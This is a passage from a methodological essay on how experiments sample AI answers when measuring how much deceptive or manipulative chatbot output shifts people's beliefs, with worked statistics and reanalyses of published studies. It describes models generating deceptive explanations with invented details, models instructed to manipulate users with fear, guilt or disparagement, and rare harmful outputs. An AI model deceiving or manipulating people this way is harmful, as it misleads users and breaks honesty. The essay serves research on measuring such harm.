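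Rare misleading answers are also harder to study with a small sample. A random draw of four answers would include no misleading ones 78% of the time. All four true shifts would then be zero, and a mixed model would probably estimate that the answers hardly differ. With 40 answers, the chance of missing every misleading one falls to 9%. A bell curve is therefore a reasonable assumption for the average of many answers, but a risky one for the average of four or for statements about individual answers.

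The standard reply to the complaint about hand-picking is that participants aren't random draws either, yet psychologists treat them as a sample. By the same reasoning, ten hand-written answers are, in a sense, a sample of those the same researchers might have written, but few readers care about that population. A confidence interval that allows for differences between the ten answers reflects the uncertainty better than one that ignores them, but it still reveals little about the answers a chatbot gives its users.

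### One matched pair, worked through

The alternative is to write answers that isolate one device. Suppose the question is whether a new bicycle helmet, the Halden 3, protects better than the older Halden 2. Both helmets are invented and, in this example, protect equally well. Participants rate the false claim that the Halden 3 protects better.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Misleading | The Halden 3 passed all twelve impact tests in last year's laboratory trial. The trial included both of the high-speed tests. |
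| Honest | The Halden 3 passed all twelve impact tests in last year's laboratory trial. The Halden 2 passed all twelve tests too. |

Every sentence in both versions is true. The misleading version implies the new helmet did better, because a reader who asked for a comparison will assume the answer contains one. The honest version adds the fact that prevents this inference.

The pair removes several confounds:

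- *Question.* Both groups judge the same claim, so its initial plausibility can't explain a difference.
- *Length.* Each version has two sentences and 21 words.
- *Confidence and tone.* Neither version hedges, praises the helmet or gives advice.
- *False statements.* Neither version contains any, so a shift can't come from a plain lie.
- *Source.* Both cite the same laboratory trial.

Danry and colleagues' two explanations of the "Abort-a-Palooza" headline differed in their verdict, truthfulness and vivid detail. Comparing them is a fair test of the whole explanation, but it can't show which of the three persuaded people.

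Even the helmet pair isn't perfectly matched. The misleading version mentions high-speed tests, which may impress readers by themselves. A researcher could check this with another version whose second sentence is "The laboratory ran the trial over three days." This version also has 21 words and leaves out the older helmet's result. If readers believe it as much as the misleading version, the omission is responsible. If belief is clearly lower, the mention of high-speed tests contributed to the effect. Any version that omits a fact but stays the same length must put something else in its place, so some check of this kind will always be necessary.

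One pair still can't show whether the result holds for other questions, so the researcher would write similar pairs on topics such as loans and medicines. Separate raters would confirm that the two answers in each pair seem equally clear and confident.

Researchers can also look for matched answers among existing texts. *Item-Wise and Distribution-Wise Matching* (2020) demonstrates this kind of selection with photographs of faces. Its program generates 50 pairs of one female and one male face, which may differ by at most 1 on age and 0.5 on face width. This is *item-wise* matching, because each face has its own counterpart. *Distribution-wise* matching requires only that the two lists be similar overall. Programs for such work have existed for some time, including Match, which MRC CBU's *Mix and Match* offers. Despite its name, Match is unrelated to Simonsohn's method.

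Selecting matched items from a pool carries a risk that writing them does not. In *Stimulus Selection As a Researcher Degree of Freedom*, Strand, Liben-Nowell and colleagues (2018) examined a common practice in research on spoken words. Researchers divide words into "low" and "high" groups on one property, then compare subsets that match on other properties. Strand and colleagues show that this can lead to wrong conclusions. The same could happen with AI answers. If misleading answers average 140 words and honest ones 100, a researcher who selects pairs of 120-word answers gets unusually short misleading answers and unusually long honest ones, and both may be unusual in other ways too. A large pool also contains many possible matched sets, so a researcher can try several and report the one that gives the desired result.

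### What matching leaves out

Advocates of stimulus sampling can accept all of this and still object that matched pairs can support the claim that a device misleads people, but can't be used to measure how much a model's ordinary answers mislead. That also depends on how often the device occurs. If a device shifts belief by an average of 8 points across ten matched pairs, but occurs in only one in 20 of the model's answers, it adds 0.4 points to the average shift over all answers. A device with half that effect would add five times as much if it occurred in every second answer.

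*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2015) illustrates the danger of relying on one set of stimuli with research on the "risky shift", the apparent tendency of groups to make riskier decisions than individuals. Almost all of this large literature used a single set, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. Repeating the experiments with new participants and the same stimuli could not have exposed the problem. The paper therefore recommends that replications use new but comparable stimuli, or the original ones plus new ones, and often a larger number in total. The advice also applies to matched pairs, since a team's ten pairs may share a peculiarity that nobody on the team has noticed.

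### Drawing answers at random from a model

The commentary's objection is much weaker if researchers draw their items at random. This was seldom practical with older materials, because no list exists of all child witnesses or all possible secrets. With a language model, researchers can easily draw prompts at random from a list, such as a log of users' questions. They then run one fixed version of the model on each prompt, with the instructions and settings that users normally get, and keep every answer, however dull.

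Such a draw represents the answers that this version of the model gives, under these instructions and settings, to prompts like those on the list. It doesn't represent other models, later versions or longer conversations. If the list comes from programmers, it doesn't represent answers to patients' questions either. Any filter further narrows the set of answers it represents.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) shows how much the filters can narrow the range of answers a study covers. It tested whether people notice when an experimenter swaps the AI response they chose for the one they rejected. The researchers curated 300 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They required responses of 50 to 500 characters, conversations of under 1,000 characters, and a minimum difference between the two texts. Each of the 50 participants then saw 20 pairs drawn at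 random from those 300 short exchanges. Results could differ for the long, structured answers that current chatbots often give.

A random draw also yields few misleading answers if the model rarely misleads. If one answer in 20 is misleading, a researcher needs 200 answers to get about ten misleading ones. A more efficient method is to have human or AI judges flag suspicious answers in a large collection, oversample those, and weight the results by each group's share of the collection. Suppose the judges flag 500 of 10,000 answers, and experiments with 50 answers from each group find an average shift of 8 points for flagged answers and 0.2 for the rest. The estimate for the whole collection is then 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.59 points. About a third of that comes from unflagged answers, which a study of flagged answers alone would have missed.

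A researcher could also combine random draws with matching by drawing the answers first, then making the smallest edit that removes the misleading device from each one that contains it. The edited text would serve as the honest counterpart. The draw would define the population of answers being studied, and the edit would isolate the device's effect. The researcher would still have to decide how to divide the participants among the answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people made 1,000 judgments, or about three for each of the 300 pairs. Three judgments per pair can contribute to an overall average but are far too few for a stimulus plot. With only ten pairs, every participant could have judged all of them, giving 50 judgments per pair. Unusual pairs would have been easier to spot, but the average would have rested on only ten pairs.

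## The case for claims about particular answers only

A representative sample of answers can seem unnecessary when a conclusion is about particular answers rather than a population of answers. If a company claims that its chatbot never misleads users about drug doses, one misleading answer about a dose refutes the claim, however unusual that answer is. A safety evaluator may also care more about a model's worst answer than its average one.

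### Existence proofs

In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook defended a similar position against critics, who often dismiss laboratory studies because the participants are unusual or the setting is artificial. Mook replied that many researchers don't intend to generalize to ordinary life, and that an artificial finding can be interesting because it shows "what can occur, even if it rarely does". He also thought a phenomenon looks more powerful if it appears under conditions that ought to prevent it. By this reasoning, an AI answer that misleads people who have just read a warning about it is more impressive than one that misleads unsuspecting readers.

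A textbook chapter, W. W. Norton's *The Criteria of Sound Research*, defends Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in much the same way. Its other example is a 1968 study by Robert Zajonc, who showed Americans fictitious Turkish words and fake Chinese characters, some many times and others only a few. The more often people saw one, the more they thought it referred to something good. Zajonc's conclusion is about familiarity in general, so it would be weak if he had used only one frequent word and one rare word, whereas an existence proof claims less and can rest on a single item.

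A claim about a particular answer still requires text that the model wrote under instructions that the researchers report. The answer about the Halden 3 helmet could show that such text misleads readers, but not that any model writes it. Researchers also need a comparison group, because readers may not believe a false answer.

### What a fixed-item analysis covers

Treating the items as fixed effects supports a conclusion about new participants from the same source who see the same texts and rate the same claims. In the running example, the shift over four questions was 6 points, with a standard error of 2.5. If another team shows the same eight texts to 400 new people, its result will have the same standard error. The difference between the two results then has a standard error of √2 × 2.5 ≈ 3.5 points, so they will be within about 7 points of each other 95% of the time. A team that uses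 other texts can't expect its result to be this close, because that result also depends on τ.

Even a claim restricted to particular answers goes beyond the data, since it covers people who did not take part in the study. Yarkoni (2020) made the general point in the title of his reply to the psychologist Daniel Lakens, who had critically reviewed his generalizability paper: *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*. Researchers who report a confidence interval are already generalizing, so they can choose only how far to generalize.

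The same distinction applies to benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers test AI systems. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues separate *benchmark accuracy*, performance on exactly those questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all potential questions like them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published their work, notes in its summary, *New Report*, that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Either measure can be the right one, but evaluators often report a single figure without saying which they mean.

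A claim about particular answers can be correct but of little practical use. A developer who learns that four answers mislead people can block those four, but most users will receive other answers.

### When the worst answer matters most

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing for rare failures is especially important where a single failure could be catastrophic, such as a model explaining how to make chlorine gas. Evaluators typically test hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day, so a model can pass the evaluation and still fail after release.

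A misleading answer usually harms only the person who reads it, but a rare answer can still reach many people. If a model gives a dangerous answer about a drug dose once in 10,000 answers and a million people ask the question, about 100 of them will read the dangerous one. A test with one answer per question would almost certainly miss that answer.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how much such tests miss. They gave five small and medium-sized safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, such as a request for help writing a deceptive email. An automated judge scored the answers. The table gives the share of requests for which a model produced at least one harmful answer. The models produced the single answer by always choosing the most likely next word, and the 10,000 answers by random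 sampling.

| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Errors by the judge could explain some of this increase. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to have a harmful answer even if none did. But the low figure for Olmo-3-7B implies an error rate below about one in 50,000, at least for that model's answers. If the judge is as accurate for the other models, its errors explain only a small part of the highest figures.

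These results support worst-case testing, but they also make a single example of a misleading answer less informative. If a model will produce almost anything after enough attempts, readers learn very little from the fact that it can produce a misleading answer. They also need to know how often it does so.

Angell and colleagues estimate this probability without generating tens of thousands of answers. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also applied the method to hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which are closer to misleading answers. A judge decides what counts as a failure, so the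 method can't show whether people believe the answers.

### Picking the most misleading answer after the test

Suppose researchers test 20 misleading answers, each to a different question. For each, 100 people read the misleading answer and 100 read the honest one. The researchers then report the answer with the largest measured shift. That answer probably ranked first partly because it is unusually misleading and partly because its readers were, by chance, unusually credulous, so its measured shift is probably too high. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

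Its size follows from σ and τ in four steps:

1. The standard error for one answer is 25 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 3.54 points.
2. The true shifts have a standard deviation of 4 points, and measurement error adds to this. The observed shifts therefore have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3.54²) = √28.5 = 5.34 points.
3. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The top answer will therefore look about 1.87 × 5.34 = 10 points more misleading than the average answer.
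4. True differences account for 16 of the 28.5 units of variance, or 56%. On average, the same share of the top answer's lead is real, which gives 0.56 × 10 = 5.6 points.

If the average true shift is 5 points, the top answer will appear to shift belief by 15 points, but its true shift will be about 10.6.

Retesting the answer on fresh participants corrects the error. Chance variation among the first 200 people doesn't affect the new results, so the second estimate will on average equal the answer's true shift. With 200 new people on each side, its standard error is 2.5 points. The researchers should report this result on its own, because pooling all 600 people would make the estimate about 1.5 points too high. A third of the pooled data would still carry the 4.4-point inflation.

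Researchers who can't recruit more people can choose the top answer using half of the participants and measure its effect using the other half. In this example, the choice would be less reliable, and the chosen answer's true lead would fall from 5.6 to about 4.7 points. Researchers can also use *shrinkage*, which pulls large estimates towards the average and which *MUSE* (2025) describes as a partial correction. The fourth step does this by multiplying the observed lead by 0.56, but how well this works depends on how well the analyst knows τ. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a method for calculating valid confidence intervals for a winner from the original data.

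However, retesting doesn't fully answer the safety evaluator's question. The true shift of the most misleading of the 20 answers is on average 1.87 × 4 = 7.5 points above the mean, but researchers using a noisy test often pick a different answer. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish two errors. The observed 10-point lead overstates the picked answer's true lead by 4.4 points and the most misleading answer's true lead by 2.5 points. They call the 1.9-point difference *regret*, the loss from picking the wrong option. Retesting the picked answer removes the first error, but the result will on average be 1.9 points below the most misleading answer's true shift.

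Selection can also produce false evidence that a misleading answer exists. If all 20 answers are harmless, the top one will still appear to shift belief by about 1.87 × 3.54 = 6.6 points. In 40% of such studies, at least one answer will show a statistically significant misleading effect, since 1 − 0.975²⁰ = 0.40. Researchers can guard against this by retesting the top answer, or by dividing the 5% significance threshold by 20, which raises the shift an answer needs for significance from 6.9 to 10.7 points.

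Reporting every significant answer instead of only the top one reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. If the average true shift were 5 points, about seven of the 20 answers would be significant. Their average measured shift would be 10.6 points, but their average true shift would be 8.1.

### Why the number of answers tried matters

The worst of 100 answers is likely to be worse than the worst of five, even if both sets come from the same model. The table assumes an average true shift of 5 points, a τ of 4, and 200 people per answer.

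| Answers tried | True shift of the worst answer | Measured shift of the answer picked | True shift of the answer picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 18.4 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 18.0 | 22.3 | 14.7 |

If one team tries five answers from a model and another team tries 100 from the same model, their worst answers will differ by about 5 points on average. A reader who doesn't know how many answers each team tried might conclude that one team had tested a more dangerous model. Researchers therefore need to report how many answers they tried, including those they read and discarded before recruiting participants. To compare the worst answers of two models, they should try the same number from each and select them in the same way.

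The figures also depend on the bell curve. If only one answer in 17 misled people, each by 17 points, a sample of five answers would include no misleading ones 74% of the time, while a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one. Once a misleading answer had been found, testing more answers wouldn't turn up a worse one.

Jones and colleagues try to predict the worst case beyond the queries they tested. They estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behavior, fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extend it. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The researchers warn that the forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

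This approach would be hard to apply to belief shifts. Jones and colleagues could compute most of their probabilities directly from the model, but researchers can measure a belief shift only by testing people. The ten largest shifts measured in an experiment would reflect a good deal of chance variation, and a forecast based on a line fitted to them would include that error.

### Wording the claim

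*Constraints on Generality (COG)*, a proposal in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, recommends that every empirical paper state the limits of its findings. Few papers identify the people, situations and stimuli to which they intend to generalize, so readers are left to assume the broadest possible claim. Many faculty members missed the flaw in Wells and Windschitl's e-mail experiment, which suggests that not everyone understands a paper's conclusions to be about its own materials.

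For studies of particular answers, suitable wording depends on how the researchers chose the text and whether they retested it.

| Design | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| One answer from a model, chosen before the test | "This answer from model X raised belief in the false claim by 8 points." |
| One answer written by the researchers | "This text, which no model wrote, raised belief in the false claim by 8 points." |
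| 20 chosen answers, treated as fixed | "On average, these 20 answers raised belief in the false claims by 5 points." |
| The top answer of 20, without a retest | "The largest of 20 measured shifts was 15 points, which probably overstates that answer's effect." |
| The top answer of 20, with a retest | "The answer with the largest shift of 20 raised belief by 11 points among new participants." |

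Each sentence also needs a confidence interval, a description of the participants and the text that the comparison group read. An overclaiming report of the study with 20 answers might say:

"Model X can shift people's beliefs by 15 points."

After a retest with 200 new people on each side, a corrected version could say:

"One misleading answer from model X raised belief in a false claim by 11 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 16) compared with an honest answer to the same question. That answer had the largest measured shift of 20 misleading answers from the model, and the 11-point estimate comes from 400 new participants from the same online platform."

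The first sentence uses the inflated figure and omits that the researchers tried 19 other answers. It also suggests that the model could change beliefs this much on any topic, although the retest covered only one question.

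## How published experiments chose their items and how much effects varied

The calculations so far assume that the true belief shift has a standard deviation of 4 points between questions. Few published experiments report this figure, but some allow a rough estimate. The experiments also show how researchers choose items, which determines what population of items, if any, an estimate describes.

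### Five experiments compared

The table's first two rows cover the two halves of the experiment by Danry and colleagues. The other three rows cover the subject areas that Akbulut and colleagues studied. They ran a separate study of each area in each of three countries, for nine studies in all.

| Experiment | Participants | Questions | AI answers shown | Items per participant | How researchers chose the items | How items entered the analysis |
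|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 589 | 28 headlines | 56 explanations, or bare labels | 20 | Filtered GPT-3's explanations for 40 headlines | Standard errors clustered by participant and headline |
| Trivia | 610 | 28 statements | 56 explanations, or bare labels | 20 | Sampled an online quiz list, then filtered as above | Same as above |
| Public policy | 10,101 across all three subjects | 3 policies per country | A new conversation for each person in the AI groups | 1 | Picked policies of national interest | Pooled |
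| Finance | Included above | 1 pair of funds per country | A new conversation for each person in the AI groups | 1 | Invented the funds | Pooled |
| Health | Included above | 3 health concerns, each with a pair of supplements | A new conversation for each person in the AI groups | 1 | Invented the supplements, and let participants pick the concern | Pooled |

Only the trivia statements were drawn at random. Danry and colleagues sampled them from 110 true-or-false quiz questions published by *Cosmopolitan*, then narrowed the set with filters. They give no rule for choosing the 40 headlines they started with for the news half, though they describe in detail how they filtered the explanations. Most of the 28 headlines that remained concern American politics or the war in Ukraine.

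### One experiment with two sets of totals

The 2024 preprint and the 2025 paper report different totals for the same experiment. In the preprint, Danry and colleagues combined the people who judged headlines with those who judged trivia and reported 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings. The 2025 paper's abstract includes only the 589 people who judged headlines and their 11,780 ratings.

The preprint's figures don't quite agree. The two groups add up to 1,199 people, and the regressions use 23,980 ratings, or 20 per person. The smaller totals leave out seven people who failed an attention check. Seven people can't change the results much, but the published methods section may confuse readers because it still attributes 23,840 ratings to 589 participants.

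The trivia half matters more than the discrepancy in the totals because it repeats the experiment with different questions. In each half, some people saw explanations and others saw only labels. The next table shows how much belief in a false statement differed between people who received deceptive feedback and those who received honest feedback, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| False statements | Gap with bare labels | Gap with explanations | Added by the explanation |
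|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 18 | 26 | 8 |
| Trivia | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Explanations made deception more effective for headlines but had no measurable added effect for trivia, where the labels alone moved people by 30 points. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so don't need an explanation to be convinced.

The experiment doesn't establish that explanations work better for headlines than for trivia, even though the result is significant only for headlines. The added effect has a standard error of 3 points for headlines and 3.75 for trivia, so the difference of about 8 points between them has a standard error of √(3² + 3.75²) = 4.8. The difference is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, and if the true effects were equal, chance would produce a difference at least as large about 11% of the time.

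### Eleven false headlines

Of the 28 headlines, 17 were true and 11 were false. People who read an honest explanation of a false headline gave it an average belief rating of 15 on the 0–100 scale, while those who read a deceptive one gave it 41. This is a large effect, but the average reader still leaned towards disbelief. Deceptive explanations had a larger effect on true headlines, lowering average belief from 69 to 34.

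The explanations varied widely in quality. For the false headline "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO", GPT-3 described a photograph of the execution, including the color of the dead man's shirt. For a false headline about Michelle Obama filing for divorce, it invented an irrelevant quotation about a presidential campaign. Honest explanations could also be poor. One supported an accurate headline about President Biden's approval ratings but called him the vice president. Because the belief shift compares the honest and deceptive explanations, an unconvincing honest one can also make a headline's result unusual.

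Danry and colleagues tested whether the logic of a deceptive explanation affects how well it works. They called an explanation logically valid if the label had to be true whenever the explanation was true. People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid, by 0.35 points on the five-point scale, or about 9 points out of 100. The researchers concluded that teaching people to spot bad logic could protect them.

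The preprint's list of materials shows that this result rests on few answers. The researchers balanced the deceptive explanations overall, with 14 valid and 14 invalid, but only four of the 11 that supported false headlines were valid. The result therefore compares four explanations with seven others, all for different headlines. Two of the valid ones concerned Elon Musk offering to buy Facebook and Russia bombing a villa owned by Biden. The invalid ones included those for the stories about Cheney's execution and Michelle Obama's divorce, which readers might have doubted more regardless of the explanation. The validity of the explanations is therefore confounded with the headlines, much as word type was confounded with the particular words in Coleman's thought experiment.

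### Conversations about policies, funds and supplements

In the public-policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, Americans discussed federal funding for public broadcasters, work requirements for the health program Medicaid, or live facial recognition by the police. Britons discussed tax breaks for private schools, high-speed rail, or facial recognition. Indians discussed replacing farm subsidies with cash, a national minimum wage, or the legal status of gig workers.

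In the financial studies, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Each country had one pair of funds, so the three studies together tested only three questions. In health, participants chose a concern from sleep, digestion and inflammation, then compared two invented supplements for it. Choosing a concern kept them interested, but people with different concerns may also differ in other ways, so comparing the three concerns would not be a fair experiment.

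The researchers measured belief from 0 to 100 but then sorted people into categories. A belief could be "strengthened" if the participant began on the model's side, or "flipped" if they began on the other side. This loses information, because moves from 60 to 61 and from 60 to 90 both count as strengthening. The results are therefore *odds ratios*, which compare the odds of an outcome after talking to the model with the odds after reading static cards, and don't give a value for τ in points.

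The researchers pooled the countries and compared conditions using chi-squared tests, which check whether an outcome is more common in some groups than chance would explain. They tested four outcomes in each subject: the two changes in belief, a commitment such as signing a petition, and a commitment of money.

The results differed by topic. On policy, both versions of the model outperformed the cards at strengthening beliefs, flipping them and winning commitments in principle. The version told to manipulate did not significantly outperform the version given only a covert goal. In finance, both versions outperformed the cards on both measures of belief, and the version told to manipulate strengthened more beliefs than the other. In health, the version given only a covert goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

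The cards may explain part of this difference. Participants in the health studies thought the cards were reviews from focus groups, while those in the finance studies thought they were summaries of analysts' opinions. Akbulut and colleagues note that the health cards were unusually effective, which would make the model seem less persuasive by comparison.

The differences between countries are also hard to interpret. Indian participants discussed policies that nobody in the other two countries saw, so a difference could come from the people, the policies or both. Britons and Americans can be compared more directly on facial recognition, because they discussed almost the same proposal and the cards contained nearly identical arguments, but no policy allows the same comparison with India. The Indian sample also differed in the health studies, where participants in all three countries chose among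 the same concerns, so the choice of policies is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

The results could have been broken down by policy. If the nine studies were about equal in size, around 125 people per country discussed each policy with each version of the model, and another 125 read the cards. With σ at 25 points, the shift for one policy would have a standard error of 25 × √(1/125 + 1/125) = 3.2 points. That is too imprecise to rank three policies reliably, but all nine policies together would give a first estimate of how much the effect varies by policy.

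### A new answer for every participant

Conversation experiments have an advantage over experiments with fixed texts because no two participants have the same conversation. A study with 2,000 people in its AI groups therefore also has 2,000 samples of the model's output. The variation in participants' results reflects differences between answers as well as between people, so an ordinary analysis accounts for both without a random effect for answers.

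This reduces precision very little. Suppose the true effects of different answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard deviation of the ratings then rises from 25 to √(25² + 4²) = 25.3 points. With four fixed answers, the same variation would add 2 points of error, and adding participants would not reduce it.

Giving each participant a separate conversation increases the number of AI answers in a study without increasing the number of questions. If everyone discusses the same pair of funds, the result may depend on those funds. Researchers also can't measure how misleading any particular conversation is, because only one person took part in it.

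### How much political messages varied

The most direct estimate of item variance comes from persuasion research. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models*, tested 720 messages on ten political issues with 25,982 people. The average message moved attitudes by 5.77 points. The standard deviation of the effect was 3.42 points between messages, 2.32 between issues and 0.98 between models.

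The running example's τ covers differences between answers as well as between questions, so the first two figures combine as variances:

τ = √(3.42² + 2.32²) = √(11.7 + 5.4) = 4.1 points.

The value of 4 is based on this. If the effects follow a bell curve, about two thirds of randomly chosen messages on randomly chosen issues have a true effect between 1.6 and 9.9 points, and about one in 12 messages moves people in the wrong direction. Differences between messages account for about two thirds of the combined variance.

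The models in this study varied widely in size, and some were weak even for 2024. A weak model sometimes produces a message that misses the point and persuades nobody, which increases the spread in effects between messages. If 15% of the messages had failed completely, the rest would have averaged 6.8 points, and the failures would account for half of the variance between messages. Without them, the standard deviation between messages would fall from 3.42 to 2.6 points, and τ would fall to about 3.5. A current model that seldom fails might therefore have a smaller τ for the same task.

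The study's findings on model size are now mainly of historical interest. In a later paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and other colleagues studied conversations instead of single messages. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, persuasion depended mainly on how many facts the model supplied, and less on the model's size or on tailoring to the individual. This suggests that one model's answers could still vary a great deal in persuasiveness, since some contain many more facts than others.

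The small standard deviation between models is consistent with *The Hidden Puppet Master*, in which two models produced nearly identical shifts. But only 115 people talked to the second model. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the true averages could easily differ by 4 points.

Persuasion is also only a proxy for deception. Readers can find a political argument about what the government should do partly convincing, but misleading answers often make a factual claim that readers either accept or reject. The effects of misleading answers could therefore vary more between items than those of political messages, and the headline experiment suggests they do.

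### Estimating τ from published standard errors

Danry and colleagues report no item variance and used no random effects. Their methods section describes the errors as independent, but according to the notes to their regression tables, they clustered the standard errors by participant and headline. Clustering allows for similarities between ratings by the same person and between ratings of the same headline. The published standard errors therefore include the uncertainty from testing only a few headlines, so a rough value of τ can be calculated from them.

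For the gap of 26 points between deceptive and honest explanations of false headlines, the calculation has three steps:

1. The published standard error is 0.14 on the five-point scale, or 3.5 points out of 100.
2. People gave about 2,340 ratings of false headlines with explanations, half of them after deceptive ones. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 28 points around the regression's predictions. If all headlines had the same true shift, the standard error would be 28 × √(1/1,170 + 1/1,170) = 1.2 points.
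3. The remaining variance is 3.5² − 1.2² = 10.8. If it all comes from differences between the 11 headlines, it equals τ²/11, so τ is √(11 × 10.8) = 10.9 points.

The table repeats the calculation for the bare labels and for the added effect of the explanation.

| Effect on belief in false headlines | Average | Published standard error | Standard error if headlines didn't differ | Implied τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
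| Deceptive instead of honest label | 18 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 7 |
| Deceptive instead of honest explanation | 26 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 11 |
| Added by the explanation | 8 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 8 |

Every deceptive label on a false headline used the same words, so the 7 points in the first row must come from differences between the headlines, such as how plausible each one seemed or how much people already knew about it. In the third row, the explanations had an average effect of 8 points with a standard deviation of about 8, so an explanation would add nothing or backfire for roughly one headline in six.

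These estimates of τ are rough, mainly because they rest on only 11 headlines. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 30% below the estimate to 75% above it, and clustered standard errors tend to be too small. Some people are also more easily misled than others, which raises the clustered standard errors. If this susceptibility had a standard deviation of 15 points, the values of τ would fall by about a point at most.

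Even so, by this calculation, nearly 90% of the variance of the 26-point estimate comes from the small number of false headlines. With unlimited participants and the same headlines, the standard error would have fallen only from 3.5 to 3.3 points. The estimate is still more than seven standard errors from zero, so the broad finding holds.

The comparison of four valid with seven invalid explanations is much less reliable. If τ is between 8 and 11 points, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of τ × √(1/4 + 1/7), or about 5 to 7 points, from the choice of headlines alone. The observed difference of 9 points is less than two standard errors, so it could easily be due to which headlines were in each group.

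### Does a larger effect vary more?

The estimates of τ range from 4 to 11 points, but so do the average effects. As a share of the average effect, τ is about 70% for the political messages, about 40% for deceptive labels and explanations, and about 100% for the added effect of an explanation.

If these ratios hold elsewhere, a study with an average shift of 5 points would have a τ between 2 and 5, so the running example's 4 points is reasonable, perhaps slightly high. A researcher who expects a shift of 25 points would need to plan for a τ of about 10. When researchers compare two similar kinds of answer, such as a deceptive explanation and a deceptive label, the variation between items may be as large as the average difference. Three ratios from two experiments are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a τ of 4 points does not suit every study.

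### Features that made answers more or less misleading

The content of AI answers predicts some of the variation between them. In their preprint, Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 split each explanation into separate claims and estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the public would think each claim supported the label. Deceptive explanations with higher scores produced more belief in false headlines. A score 0.2 higher was associated with about 6 more points of belief out of 100. GPT-4's estimate of how true the claims would seem made no significant difference.

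The length of a deceptive explanation mattered only for true headlines. Belief in the true headline rose slightly with each additional word, so an explanation ten words longer was about 7 points less effective. The researchers suggest that a long explanation may alert readers to the deception. They ran these analyses after seeing the data, on only 28 deceptive explanations, so the results are better used as hypotheses for a new experiment than as findings about AI answers in general.

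The researchers also compared the honest and deceptive explanations on word count, sentiment, reading level and subjectivity, and found no significant differences. This makes it less likely that length or tone explains the overall effect. But with only 28 explanations of each kind, the test would miss a moderate difference, and the two explanations of a single headline could still differ even if the averages were similar.

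Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to detect eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, then correlated each tactic with the outcomes. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs when the model they talked to appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. An average over all "manipulative" answers would therefore combine tactics that seem to work with tactics that seem to backfire.

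These correlations don't show that a tactic caused the result. The model may have appealed to fear or guilt because a participant was already resisting, in which case resistance would explain both the tactic and the lack of change. The researchers also didn't correct this analysis for the number of correlations they tested, so a few could be significant by chance.

### The spread between participants

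The running example also assumes that ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points between people who read the same text. This is reasonable given the tables published by Danry and colleagues, in which the residual standard deviation on the five-point scale was 1.13 for headlines (28 points out of 100) and 1.27 for trivia (32 points).

Both figures are somewhat too high for the running example because they include differences in how believable the statements were to begin with. If the headlines' initial believability had a standard deviation of 10 points, removing those differences would reduce 28 to about 26.

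Researchers can also ask people to rate their belief before and after they read the answer, then analyze the change. Danry and colleagues did this, and the size of the change had a standard deviation of 0.95 on the five-point scale, or 24 points. This figure ignores the direction of the change, and the standard deviation with direction included must be at least as large. Measuring belief beforehand therefore removed less noise than one might hope. People who give an extreme first rating have more room to move in one direction than the other, and some people ignore the AI while others change their minds completely.

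The slider's starting position may also have influenced these changes. After the AI's feedback, the slider started at the participant's first rating, so anyone who left it there recorded no change. A blank slider might have produced larger changes, or only more random variation.

### Open data for a better estimate

Researchers could estimate τ directly instead of using the rough values, because Danry and colleagues have published their ratings and materials on GitHub and Zenodo. About 107 people read each of the 56 explanations of headlines. For each of the 28 headlines, researchers could subtract the average rating after the honest explanation from the average after the deceptive one, reversing the sign for true headlines. Each difference would have a standard error of about 28 × √(1/107 + 1/107) = 3.8 points.

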